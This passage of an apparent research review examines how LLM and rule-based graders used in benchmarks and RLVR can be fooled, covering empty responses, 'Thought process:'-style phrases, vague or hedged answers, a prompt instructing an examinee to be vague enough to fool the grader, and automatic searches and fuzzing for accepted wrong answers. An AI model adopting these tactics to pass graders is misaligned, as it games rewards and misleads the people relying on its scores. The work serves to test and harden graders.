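| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The mathematics results fit both explanations well. They also rule out a simple tendency to accept every response, which would have persisted after the change. On NaturalReasoning, however, the 72B model still accepted half of the empty responses when there was no question to solve, so those acceptances must have another cause. Reference answers in that set are often long, and the grader may mistake a long reference for the solution it is supposed to grade, but nobody has tested this.

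Removing the question from the grader's input is also a practical defence, which Zhao and colleagues recommend for mathematics. They advise caution in other subjects because a grader often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. For example, if the reference is "B" and the candidate gives the text of option B, a grader without the question cannot match them.

Model size gives weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Acceptance was lowest at 0.5 billion, high at 1.5 and 3 billion, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and high at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's result means little, since its verdicts barely agreed with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10). The self-solving explanation predicts the rise among the largest models, because they solve more problems. The rise at 1.5 and 3 billion needs a different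 explanation, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models notice a loose similarity in meaning but can't check it closely. Llama 3 shows no comparable effect of size, with an acceptance rate of 76.9% at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized graders, but they base this on one model family, Qwen2.5, and one prompt.

A better test is to compare easy problems with hard ones. If graders accept empty responses because they have solved the problem, they should accept more of them on GSM8K than on AIME. Zhao and colleagues ran four models both with a one-word verdict and with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning prompt, they took the majority of five verdicts for each response. Their figures, averaged over the ten responses, are as follows.

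| Grader | One word: GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Reasoning and vote: GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

With reasoning, all four models accept responses that contain no answer most often on the easiest set and least often on the hardest, and within each family the larger model accepts them more often. One would expect this if the models solve the problem as they reason, find that their own solution matches the reference, and accept the response.

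The pattern mostly disappears when the grader gives a one-word verdict. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the empty responses on AIME, although it could solve few of those problems, and certainly not without writing anything down, so self-solving can't be the reason. Thakur and colleagues' explanation, that the grader passes a plausible reference, seems more likely for these verdicts. The self-solving explanation came from Claude 4, yet that model accepted 4.7% of the empty responses on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, which is harder. Perhaps it tried to solve mainly the hard problems.

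Testing with wrong reference answers would separate these possibilities more directly. A grader that solves the problem would usually reject a wrong reference because it disagrees with the grader's own solution, while one that only checks whether the reference looks plausible would still accept many wrong references, at least if they were close to the right ones.

Reasoning and voting did not work as a defence. Across all five sets, they lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The 72B model's rate fell most on Multi-subject RLVR, from 51.4% to 5.3%, and rose on GSM8K and MATH.

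Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning and voting only together, but voting probably did not make the 7B model worse. If each of five independent verdicts had a 13% chance of being yes, the majority would be yes only about 2% of the time, so the jump from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K must come almost entirely from the reasoning. Voting helps when a grader's mistakes are occasional, but if each verdict has a 90% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong 99% of the time.

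### Training a grader on truncated solutions

Zhao and colleagues built the Master-RMs by adding non-answers to a grader's training data. They started with the 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM. Each has a question, a reference answer, a response from a small Qwen model and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They then sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences typically restate the task, like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". Zhao and colleagues labelled all 20,000 as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data.

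The training data contained sentences rather than punctuation marks, and it included none of the ten test responses. The near-zero rates for blank spaces and colons therefore show that the resistance extends beyond the examples the models saw. Master-RM-7B also agreed with human labels as closely as GPT-4o did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for both) and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, against 95.0% for Multi-sub RM, so the resistance did not come from rejecting everything.

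The 20,000 truncated solutions account for only part of the improvement. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%, while Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and the same 160,000 original examples, accepted 1.1%, so most of the improvement came without the truncated solutions. Some of it may also come from the prompt, because the trained graders used their own, with an instruction to treat an unclear or incomplete solution as incorrect. The added examples helped most clearly on NaturalReasoning, where average acceptance fell from 5.2% for Multi-sub RM to 0.7% for Master-RM-7B.

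The zeros are strong evidence that a grader rejects the responses in the test, but they are little evidence of how it handles other wrong answers. If a grader accepts none of 5,000 colons, the true rate at which it accepts a colon on similar questions is very probably below 0.1%. Master-RM-7B still gave the wrong verdict on 15.6% of the items in the Hard subset of VerifyBench, which consists of answers that models actually wrote. The ten responses also include no claims of correctness or fake system messages, which fooled several graders in Huang and colleagues' study. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of a solution, where a model reflects on its work or checks it, still need to be tested.

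They also describe the Master-RMs as safe to use in RLVR, but report no training run that uses one as the reward source.

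## Controlled tests with vague, hedged and padded wrong answers

A grader can reject a lone colon without understanding the subject, because a colon is wrong for any question. A vague, hedged or padded answer looks like a real attempt and may be true but incomplete, so the grader has to compare its content with the reference. The correct label can also depend on the grading rule, as with "A few hours" in the train example.

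### Three answers under four grading rules

LoCoMo, a benchmark for AI memory systems, contains questions about long conversations between two people. For example, a question might be what Maria bought her brother for his birthday, with "a blue mountain bike" as the reference answer. A system that finds the right part of the conversation but misses the detail might answer, "I'm not certain, but it was something for his outdoor hobbies."

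*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reproduces a LoCoMo grading prompt from two memory systems, Mem0 and EverMemOS. The prompt tells the grader to be "generous" and to accept an answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference, so the answer about outdoor hobbies passes. The same answer fails under the stricter LoCoMo prompt in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), which tells the grader to reject answers too vague to be equivalent to the reference.

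Two other prompts fall in between. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference and tells the grader to ignore linguistic cues, such as expressions of doubt. The SimpleQA prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* has a third grade, "not attempted", for answers like "around 100k" that neither confirm nor contradict the reference.

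| Candidate answer | Touches on the same topic | Matches, implies or covers | SimpleQA prompt | Not too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain, but it was something for his outdoor hobbies." | correct | incorrect | not attempted | incorrect |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it was a blue mountain bike." | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| "A blue mountain bike, or maybe a tent or a kayak." | correct | correct | incorrect | probably incorrect |

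Some rules deal with padding directly. *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark built from US drug labels, fails an answer that adds unsupported clinical claims, even if everything else matches. The rule-based grader in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) accepts an answer that contains the reference word for word, but only up to a maximum length. The limit is five times the length of the reference or 15 tokens more than it, whichever is larger. This stops a model from passing by copying the whole source passage, but a short list of guesses can still pass. For the reference "3 hours", the answer "3 hours, or perhaps 4 hours, or 5 hours" is well under the limit.

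### Expressions of doubt usually cost points

Adding "I'm not sure" to a wrong answer usually makes a grader less likely to accept it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases of confidence or doubt to the answers, and annotators checked the edited versions. Five models then graded each answer against a reference, with and without the added phrases.

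In answers originally written by GPT-4, expressions of doubt cut GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers from 18% to 11%, and Llama 3 8B's from 53% to 13%. But they also cut acceptance of right answers, from 93% to 74% for GPT-4o and from 95% to 48% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rates changed much less, and GPT-4-turbo accepted hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones, whether right or wrong. Human graders were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

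These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment separates doubt from vagueness, because the hedged answers kept their specific content. Leaving out the specifics would help a wrong answer pass more than adding "I'm not sure" would.

### Three tactics on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether a model can raise its score by being vague or long-winded. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the examinees, answered 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without seeing the reference answers. They first wrote ordinary answers of three or four sentences, then answered again under each of three prompts:

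- The verbose prompt asked for 10 to 15 sentences.
- The several-answers prompt suggested offering more than one answer when unsure. It also asked the examinee to stay vague enough to fool the grader, and said that accuracy was not required.
- The contradiction prompt showed the examinee the multiple-choice options. It had to put the option it thought most correct near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and present them as equally valid.

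One MMLU-Pro question asks how the wavelengths emitted by a doubly ionized lithium atom compare with those of hydrogen. The ordinary answer was that they are one-ninth as long. The several-answers version was that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". This is true and on topic, but it doesn't give the number.

The graders were GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B, with a prompt that began "You are a strict grader". Khatore and colleagues report that all three tactics lowered the average score, except with Gemma on GPQA Diamond. But in their detailed results for the several-answers tactic on GPQA Diamond, the average also rose slightly in two of Qwen3-4B's four yes-or-no comparisons.

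They also counted how often the tactic improved the verdict on a question. The ranges below cover both examinees and both quantitative and qualitative questions.

| Grader | Yes-or-no grading: rejection became acceptance | Graded scoring: mark went up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8–9.4% | 17.4–47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1–3.8% | 32.6–48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8–6.5% | 20.7–34.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–7.6% | 13.0–28.3% |

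As a yes-or-no grader on GPQA Diamond, Gemma gave far higher scores than the other graders and accepted every answer on some subsets. Its low figures are therefore not a sign of robustness, because it made few rejections that could be overturned.

The falls in average score are weaker evidence than they look. The several-answers prompt told the examinee it didn't need to be accurate, so the examinee probably gave vague answers to many questions it would otherwise have got right, as in the lithium example. Rejecting those answers lowers the average, but the fall is little evidence of how the grader treats vague answers to questions the examinee would have got wrong anyway.

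The flip rates are closer to what a tester wants to know, but they aren't false acceptance rates either. They are percentages of all questions, including those where the ordinary answer had already passed. If half the ordinary answers had passed, a flip rate of 9.4% would mean that the tactic turned about 19% of the failures into passes. Nobody labelled the new answers, so some of those that flipped to a pass may have been right.

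### Yes-or-no grading and graded scoring

Khatore and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no grading is more robust than a score between 0 and 1. The large gap in the table overstates the difference, because under graded scoring any increase counts as a success, even from 0.2 to 0.3. The average scores give a fairer comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B as the examinee, the several-answers tactic slightly raised the average in seven of eight comparisons under graded scoring and in three of eight under yes-or-no grading. With GPT-4.1 mini as the examinee, the average fell in all eight comparisons under graded scoring, perhaps because the stronger model had more right answers to lose.

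The case for graded scoring is that some answers are partly right. *SocialMemBench* (2026), which tests memory of group chats, includes questions whose answer is a list of people. Yes-or-no grading would give an answer with four of five names the same score as one with none. The benchmark's graded rubric limits the obvious abuses. An answer that attributes a fact to the wrong person gets at most 0.3, and a long answer earns no more than a short one with the same content. The developers added the second rule because early versions of the grader had marked down short correct answers.

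Partial credit can still reward vagueness. The 0-to-3 rubric in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a vague or generic answer 1 point and a wrong answer 0. If a fully correct answer gets 3, a system that is less than one-third sure of its best guess will score higher on average by staying vague. *Vestrum* (2026) addresses this by reporting both strict accuracy, which requires every fact and no contradictions, and lenient accuracy, which also counts partial answers, so readers can see how much of a score comes from partial answers.

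### The LoCoMo audit

The highest acceptance rate in these tests comes from an audit of LoCoMo. Penfield Labs (2026) reports in *We audited LoCoMo* that it generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of 1,540 questions. GPT-4o-mini, using the settings and prompts of published LoCoMo evaluations, accepted 62.81% of these answers.

GPT-4o-mini caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but passed nearly two-thirds of the answers that named the right topic and left out every detail. The 63% rate therefore applies almost entirely to vague answers, and a set with many specific errors would have had a much lower rate.

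If GPT-4o-mini was given the generous prompt from Mem0 and EverMemOS, which says to pass answers that are on topic, then it was following instructions when it passed vague answers, and the prompt is mainly at fault. Taken literally, though, that prompt would also pass most wrong names and dates, since they are on topic too. The verdicts fit a different rule somewhat better, in which the grader rejects answers that contradict the reference and usually passes the rest.

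At these rates, a memory system could score higher by being vague. Suppose its best guess is right with probability p, and the grader passes every right answer. A guess then scores p + 0.11 × (1 − p) on average and a vague answer scores 0.63, so the vague answer scores higher whenever p is below about 58%.

Penfield has a commercial interest in the result. It discloses in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* that it works on its own memory project, and G2's *Penfield Memory* lists the product with a paid plan. Rival systems advertise their LoCoMo scores, so Penfield benefits if readers stop trusting those scores. But it published its scripts, so anyone can repeat the test. The labels depend on how Penfield generated the answers. Some of LoCoMo's reference answers are also wrong, but too few to explain a rate of 63%.

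Papers continued to use the generous wording after the audit. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) pairs it with a newer grader, GPT-5-mini. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (November 2026) still uses GPT-4o-mini for all 1,540 questions.

### LoCoMo graders on ordinary answers

Penfield Labs argues that when a grader accepts 63% of wrong answers, smaller differences between scores can't be interpreted. This overstates the problem, because Penfield designed those answers to be vague, and checks on ordinary LoCoMo answers gave much better results.

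*EverMemOS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human raters 98.4% of the time on 25 LoCoMo answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Together, those figures imply that only about two of the 25 answers were wrong, which is too few to estimate how often the grader passes wrong answers. *REMem* (2026) gives better evidence. Its grader agreed with people on 93 of 100 answers. People judged 29 of the answers wrong, and the grader passed five of those, or 17%. The five had incomplete lists or mistakes about time. With so few wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%.

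The largest check, in *LazyMem* (2026), found the opposite tendency. Three experts reviewed 3,768 LoCoMo verdicts and agreed with 92.2% of them. The grader's mistakes lowered every system's score, so it must have wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

*EvalMem* (2026) found four disagreements in a sample of 120 answers from three memory benchmarks. Some involved long answers that either included outdated details alongside the right value or hedged before guessing. Padding and hedging therefore occasionally cause disagreements even when nobody is trying to fool the grader. *EvalMem* also found that regrading LoCoMo answers with GPT-4o changed average scores by at most 0.6 points. This small change is reassuring about ordinary answers, but two graders could agree this closely and still both accept vague ones.

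### Guessing strategies in a medical exam

Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested three ways that students try to get credit when they don't know an answer. They tested them on ACTA, a program that scores short answers in medical exams. ACTA finds the most similar response that people have already scored and, if the two are similar enough, gives the new answer the same score. It therefore has many reference responses for each question, both right and wrong.

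ACTA was very accurate on 36,735 real responses to 71 questions (an F1 score of 0.98). The researchers then simulated students who copied words from the description of the patient, submitted a summary of it, or listed the correct diagnosis together with a plausible wrong one. Under the exam's rules, an answer that lists both is wrong.

| Strategy | ACTA before extra training | After training on all three strategies | After training on the other two only | GPT-4 |
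|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the case | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong diagnoses mixed | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The percentages are false acceptance rates. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in which listing several answers succeeded 57% of the time against a similar system.

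Adding simulated answers to the training data worked well, and ACTA stayed about as accurate on real responses. The training also gave some protection against strategies it hadn't included. ACTA accepted only 6.7% of mixed answers after training on summaries and copied words, but training on summaries and mixed answers didn't reduce its acceptance of copied words. Combining ACTA with four medical language models lowered acceptance rates further, to between 1.4% and 3.5% when the training covered all three strategies.

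GPT-4 had the opposite weakness from ACTA. It rejected nearly all mixed answers but accepted 11% of those made of copied words. In this test, GPT-4 was given the question and the response but no reference answer, and there were only 100 examples of each type. Its explanations suggest that it sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the response with it, similar to the self-solving that Zhao and colleagues noticed in Claude 4. On real responses, it could also be too lenient with vague terms, such as "heart disease" for a specific heart condition.

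### Whether the results conflict

The three studies produced very different numbers, but they measured different things.

| | Several-answers tactic | LoCoMo audit | Mixed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | examinee that did not know the reference | tester who did | simulation using a known right answer |
| Grading rule | strict match | published LoCoMo prompts, often generous | any wrong diagnosis fails |
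| Grader | four small language models | GPT-4o-mini | ACTA |
| Measure | rejections that became acceptances, out of all questions | acceptance of wrong answers | acceptance of wrong answers |
| Result | 0–9.4% | 63% | 43.5% |

Prompt leniency probably explains much of the gap between the first two. Grader strength is a less likely cause, because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B are small models too, and the several-answers tactic seldom changed their verdicts. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) shows how much an instruction can matter. Mistral Small marked about 570 exam answers under several instructions, and its marks were on average 2.4 points too low with a neutral instruction and 3.6 points too high with a lenient one.

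The choice of measure also accounts for some of the gap. Khatore and colleagues' flip rate would be higher if it counted only questions that the examinee had failed. Regrading Penfield's 1,540 answers with Khatore and colleagues' strict prompt would test the prompt's effect directly. Neither study did this, so it is unknown how much of the 63% comes from the prompt.

### The case for answer matching, and its limits

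The best argument for trusting these graders is their record on models that are simply trying to answer. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. On MATH, even a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 against a rule-based check. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, small Qwen3 models agreed with a human grader nearly as well as a second human did. Khatore and colleagues' results also show that a developer who simply told a model to be vague would usually lose points. With a strict prompt, answer matching looks reliable enough for an ordinary benchmark.

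The weakness of this argument is that the tactics were simple and, as Khatore and colleagues acknowledge, used the same prompts for every question without adjusting them to what the grader accepted. A model that became vague only where its ordinary answer would fail would keep all its existing points, and its score would rise by the flip rate, or up to 9.4 points in their tests. No model can predict its failures perfectly, but training on the grader's verdicts could make it better at choosing when to be vague than a model following a fixed prompt.

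Chandak and colleagues did not test vague answers, multiple answers or optimization against the grader. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching attracts suspicion. Penfield's *Proposal* would require a benchmark's grader to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers before launch. With the audit's prompts, GPT-4o-mini would fail that test even on wrong names and dates.

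## Tests made by altering known answers and by automatic search

A tester can make realistic wrong answers without asking people to label each one. The reference answer is right by definition, so the tester can alter it with a known effect on correctness. Changing "3 hours" to "180 minutes" leaves the answer right, while changing it to "4 hours" makes it wrong. The tester then checks whether the grader accepts the altered answers that are still right and rejects those that are now wrong.

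Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They use it when they can't easily tell what output a program should give but know how two of its outputs should be related. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 2 to ten decimal places, but a correct program must return the same value for 2 and for π − 2. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, trace the method to a 1998 paper. They describe invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same after the change, and directional tests, in which it should move in a stated direction.

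Normally, a failed metamorphic test shows that one of two outputs is wrong but not which one. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives an example in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model's verdicts on two related inputs conflict, and a person has to read the inputs to see that the first verdict was right. Tests of reference-based graders avoid this problem because the grader should accept the reference itself, so the alteration determines the correct verdict on each altered copy.

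### Rewrites that keep the answer right

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four rule-based graders on altered versions of 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic. Xin used 43 kinds of alteration, and the tests produced 307,420 verdicts. Many of the alterations, such as writing a fraction as a decimal or adding a full stop, guarantee an equivalent answer, so any rejection of the altered answer is a false rejection.

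Xin counted a rewrite only if the grader claims to handle answers of that kind. The acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, but they cover different sets of rewrites because the graders claim to handle different kinds of answer. Xin nevertheless describes this as a range on identical inputs. The last column below compares all four graders on the same 31,266 rewrites, using Xin's rejection rates for the kinds of answer that the main figures leave out.

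| Rule-based grader | Accepted, kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Three-step grader (strings, numbers, algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | about 42% |

The last two rows are both Math-Verify, run with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. A benchmark report that names only Math-Verify therefore omits settings that can change the scores.

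With Math-Verify's default setting, which reads the LaTeX notation that models use for mathematics, 93% of false rejections involved whitespace or punctuation. For example, the grader accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

The three-step grader was right every time it gave a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites. Xin reports crashes separately from rejections. This matters even more when the answers are wrong, because a program that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false acceptance rate of zero.

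These percentages don't estimate how often the graders reject right answers in normal use, because models don't write all of these variants equally often. Math-Verify, for example, passed 88% of the right answers in the hardest of Huang and colleagues' four mathematics sets. Without the synthetic answers, the rates in the first column run from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin didn't test language models as graders, but the same rewrites could be used to test them, since the labels don't depend on the type of grader.

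### Changes that make the answer wrong

The same method can find false acceptances if the change guarantees a wrong answer. Xin changed 1,287 numerical answers by adding or subtracting one. Three of the graders rejected all the altered answers. The three-step grader rejected them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more.

The cause is a relative tolerance of 0.0001. The grader accepts a candidate c for a reference r if

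|c − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

When c and r differ by 1, this condition holds if r is at least 10,000. The grader therefore accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, which would be reasonable for a measurement but is wrong for a count. Its false acceptance rate on this test was 16% because 206 of the 1,287 references were at least 10,000. The rate depends on the share of references that large, so a different set of references could have produced any rate from 0% to 100%.

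Answers with several parts can be altered in more ways. Suppose the question is "What was the lowest temperature at the weather station last winter, when did it occur, and did the lake freeze?" The reference is "−12.4 °C, at dawn on 8 January, and the lake froze", and an answer passes only if every part is right.

| Change | Altered part | Where the guarantee can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign | 12.4 °C | a question that asks how many degrees below zero it was |
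| Change the unit | −12.4 °F | a grading rule that ignores units |
| Change the last digit | −12.5 °C | a rule that allows rounding |
| Move the date by a day | 9 January | the station reached −12.4 °C on both days |
| Replace a word | at dusk | the program picks a synonym, such as "daybreak" |
| Negate a clause | the lake did not freeze | only part of the lake froze |

All six altered answers are wrong if the facts are simple and the rule is strict, but a program that applies these changes to thousands of questions will also produce some answers that are right. Liu and colleagues recorded several such cases while annotating answers for VerifierBench. For example, if a question asks for the size of a decrease, −5 and 5 can both be right, because some writers use a minus sign to show the decrease and others don't. If the reference lists several acceptable answers and the question needs only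 one, a candidate that gives any one of them is right.

Removing a unit is riskier than changing it, because the answer may still be correct without the unit. Zhao, Shi and Shi describe a question that asks for a torque in newton metres, with "6.79Nm" as the reference. Their AutoVerifier system has a rule that accepts "6.79" here because the question already fixes the unit. The rule doesn't apply if the question leaves the unit open or the candidate contains several final numbers. Yes-or-no questions are much safer, because a candidate whose final answer is "No" is wrong when the reference is "Yes", however good its explanation sounds.

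Changes to ordinary prose are the hardest to guarantee. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that even a misspelling or a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident. Ludwick and Hsiao check three things before they use an altered case:

- The planned change suits what the grader is supposed to measure. Changing −12.4 to −12.5 fails this check if the rule allows rounding.
- The new text really contains the change. If a language model was supposed to negate the clause about the lake but only reworded it, the case fails.
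- The expected effect holds for this particular case. Moving the date fails if both days were equally cold.

Ludwick and Hsiao work with graders that score qualities such as toxicity without a reference answer, but the same three checks apply to graders that compare answers with a reference. They use language models to generate the checks automatically, which allows many more tests, but the way a test is made no longer guarantees that its label is correct.

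### Adding words to wrong answers

Another option is to start with a wrong answer and make a change that shouldn't affect the grade. Anna Filighera and colleagues inserted adjectives and adverbs into students' wrong answers on school tests to get grading programs to accept them. *GradingAttack* (2026) cites their study among earlier work on fooling automatic graders.

Adding adjectives and adverbs to an answer usually doesn't change whether it is correct. If a student writes that plants absorb oxygen to make sugar, the answer is still wrong after it is changed to say that they "quickly absorb fresh oxygen". But some adverbs, such as "never" and "hardly", can reverse a statement, so a tester needs to exclude them or reread the altered answers. The grading programs in such studies predate the use of large language models as graders, so their failures are weak evidence about current graders,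 though the same method is easy to use on current ones.

### A bank of constructed science answers

A tester can also build whole answers from parts with known labels, instead of altering one detail. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, did this for 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten facts that an answer might contain, and for each fact Zhu prepared a distractor, a sentence on the same subject that doesn't state the fact. A program built 210 answers by including a random subset of the facts. Where it left a fact out, it inserted the distractor 65% of the time and nothing otherwise.

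Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each of the ten facts as present in or missing from each answer. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 85 of those 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. The model accepted 10.4% of the missing facts (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Zhu's figures imply that 84 of the 85 errors were false acceptances.

One answer explaining how a refrigerator works contains the distractor "Evaporation releases heat into the interior", which reverses the direction of heat flow. The grader correctly gave no credit for the fact that this sentence replaced. But it credited the answer with describing an expansion valve, which the answer never mentions. The answer does say that expansion cools the refrigerant, so the grader may have inferred the valve from that.

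The 10.4% includes both facts that a distractor replaced and facts that were absent, as the valve was, so it does not measure how often the model accepts a distractor. Five of the 130 checklist lines in the scored answers accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and rewriting those five lines might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

The 4.72% error rate is a low estimate because the facts appear word for word in the answers, which makes them easier to find than in a student's own phrasing, and because Zhu excluded the 30 answers without usable verdicts. Counting every verdict on those answers as an error would raise the rate to 18.3%. Zhu's checklist task also differs from deciding whether a whole answer matches a reference. Even so, the bank shows that a fairly recent model can be strongly biased towards accepting an answer that is on the right topic but lacks the required fact.

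### How an automatic search works

All of these tests use changes that somebody thought of in advance. An automatic search uses the grader's own verdicts to decide what to try next. A full search has seven steps:

1. Start with seeds, such as altered reference answers or phrases that have fooled other graders.
2. Vary them. A program or a language model rewords, pads, shortens or combines the seeds.
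3. Check the label of each new candidate without using the grader.
4. Give the candidate to the grader, with the same prompt and settings that the benchmark or training run uses.
5. Keep the wrong answers that the grader accepts, and use them as seeds for the next round.
6. Shorten each one by removing words for as long as the answer stays wrong and the grader still accepts it. The words that remain show what triggers the mistake.
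7. Group the results by cause. Xin's 206 accepted answers, for example, all come from one tolerance setting.

The label check is the easiest step to neglect. The search keeps every answer the grader accepts, including any that a change has accidentally left correct or made correct. Without a good check, a tester could collect a long list of "errors" that are actually correct verdicts.

### Fuzzing rule-based graders

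Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to find those it handles badly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to the kind of graders that supply rewards in RLVR. The graders are all rule-based code that checks mathematical answers, calls to software tools, or short programs, and Ray planted bugs in most of them. Ray paired each faulty grader with a stricter version and looked for responses that the faulty one accepted and the stricter one rejected.

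The faulty mathematics grader accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Many of them mentioned the reference number before giving a different final answer, like "3 hours. No, wait: 4 hours." The strict version accepted none, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because Ray wrote it with the same kinds of mistake in mind.

The intermediate versions are more informative because they show which repairs helped. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced accepted responses from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory final answers removed none of the remaining 28, but a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all.

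Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the reference value appeared in the text without a marked final answer. A benchmark that doesn't require a marker might reasonably pass some of these, so Ray calls the result a mismatch between two rules. A stricter grader built on SymPy, an algebra program, accepted none of the 60, but it couldn't read 24 of the 100 responses in the full set. A validator for tool calls also had no false acceptances, because it couldn't read any of its 80 test cases.

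Feedback made the search much more productive. In the first round, 51% of the mathematics cases exposed a planted bug. Ray then varied the successful cases again, and 100% of the cases in the next round exposed one.

Ray also reports a search that drew tool calls from a fixed pool and, in 98 of 100 trials, found one that fooled the faulty grader within two queries. But that grader accepted 87% of the wrong tool calls in the main test, so if the pool was similar, two random draws would succeed about 98% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence of how faulty this grader was than of how hard it is to find a bug in a good one.

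### Searching for phrases with similar meanings

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a simpler automatic search could find more phrases like "Thought process:". They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and single words from a simplified Wikipedia, worked solutions to mathematics problems, and a dictionary database. They converted each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the entries whose embeddings were closest to those of three known phrases. For each known phrase, they picked two of the five closest entries at random and tested them on the language model GPT-4o.

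The table gives the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4o accepted each phrase.

| Known phrase | Accepted | Similar phrases from the search | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 53.6% | "Let's do this step by step." | 50.0% |
| | | "Let me solve it step by step." | 42.8% |
| "Solution" | 40.1% | "Solution:" | 36.6% |
| | | "The solution" | 7.6% |
| "Thought process:" | 21.1% | "mental process" | 16.1% |
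| | | "Thought experiment" | 4.8% |

All six new phrases fooled GPT-4o at least some of the time, so blocking the original three would not fix the problem. But no new phrase beat its original on GSM8K, and the few that did on the other four question sets won by less than two points. Similarity in meaning also did not reliably predict how often a phrase would work. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" almost five times as often as "The solution", although the two mean nearly the same thing.

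The search found phrases similar to known ones because it looked only for those. It ranked phrases by their embeddings and tested them on the grader only at the end, so it could not move towards phrases that worked better. A search that used GPT-4o's verdicts to choose candidates could have tried phrases less similar to the known ones.

### From collected errors to training data

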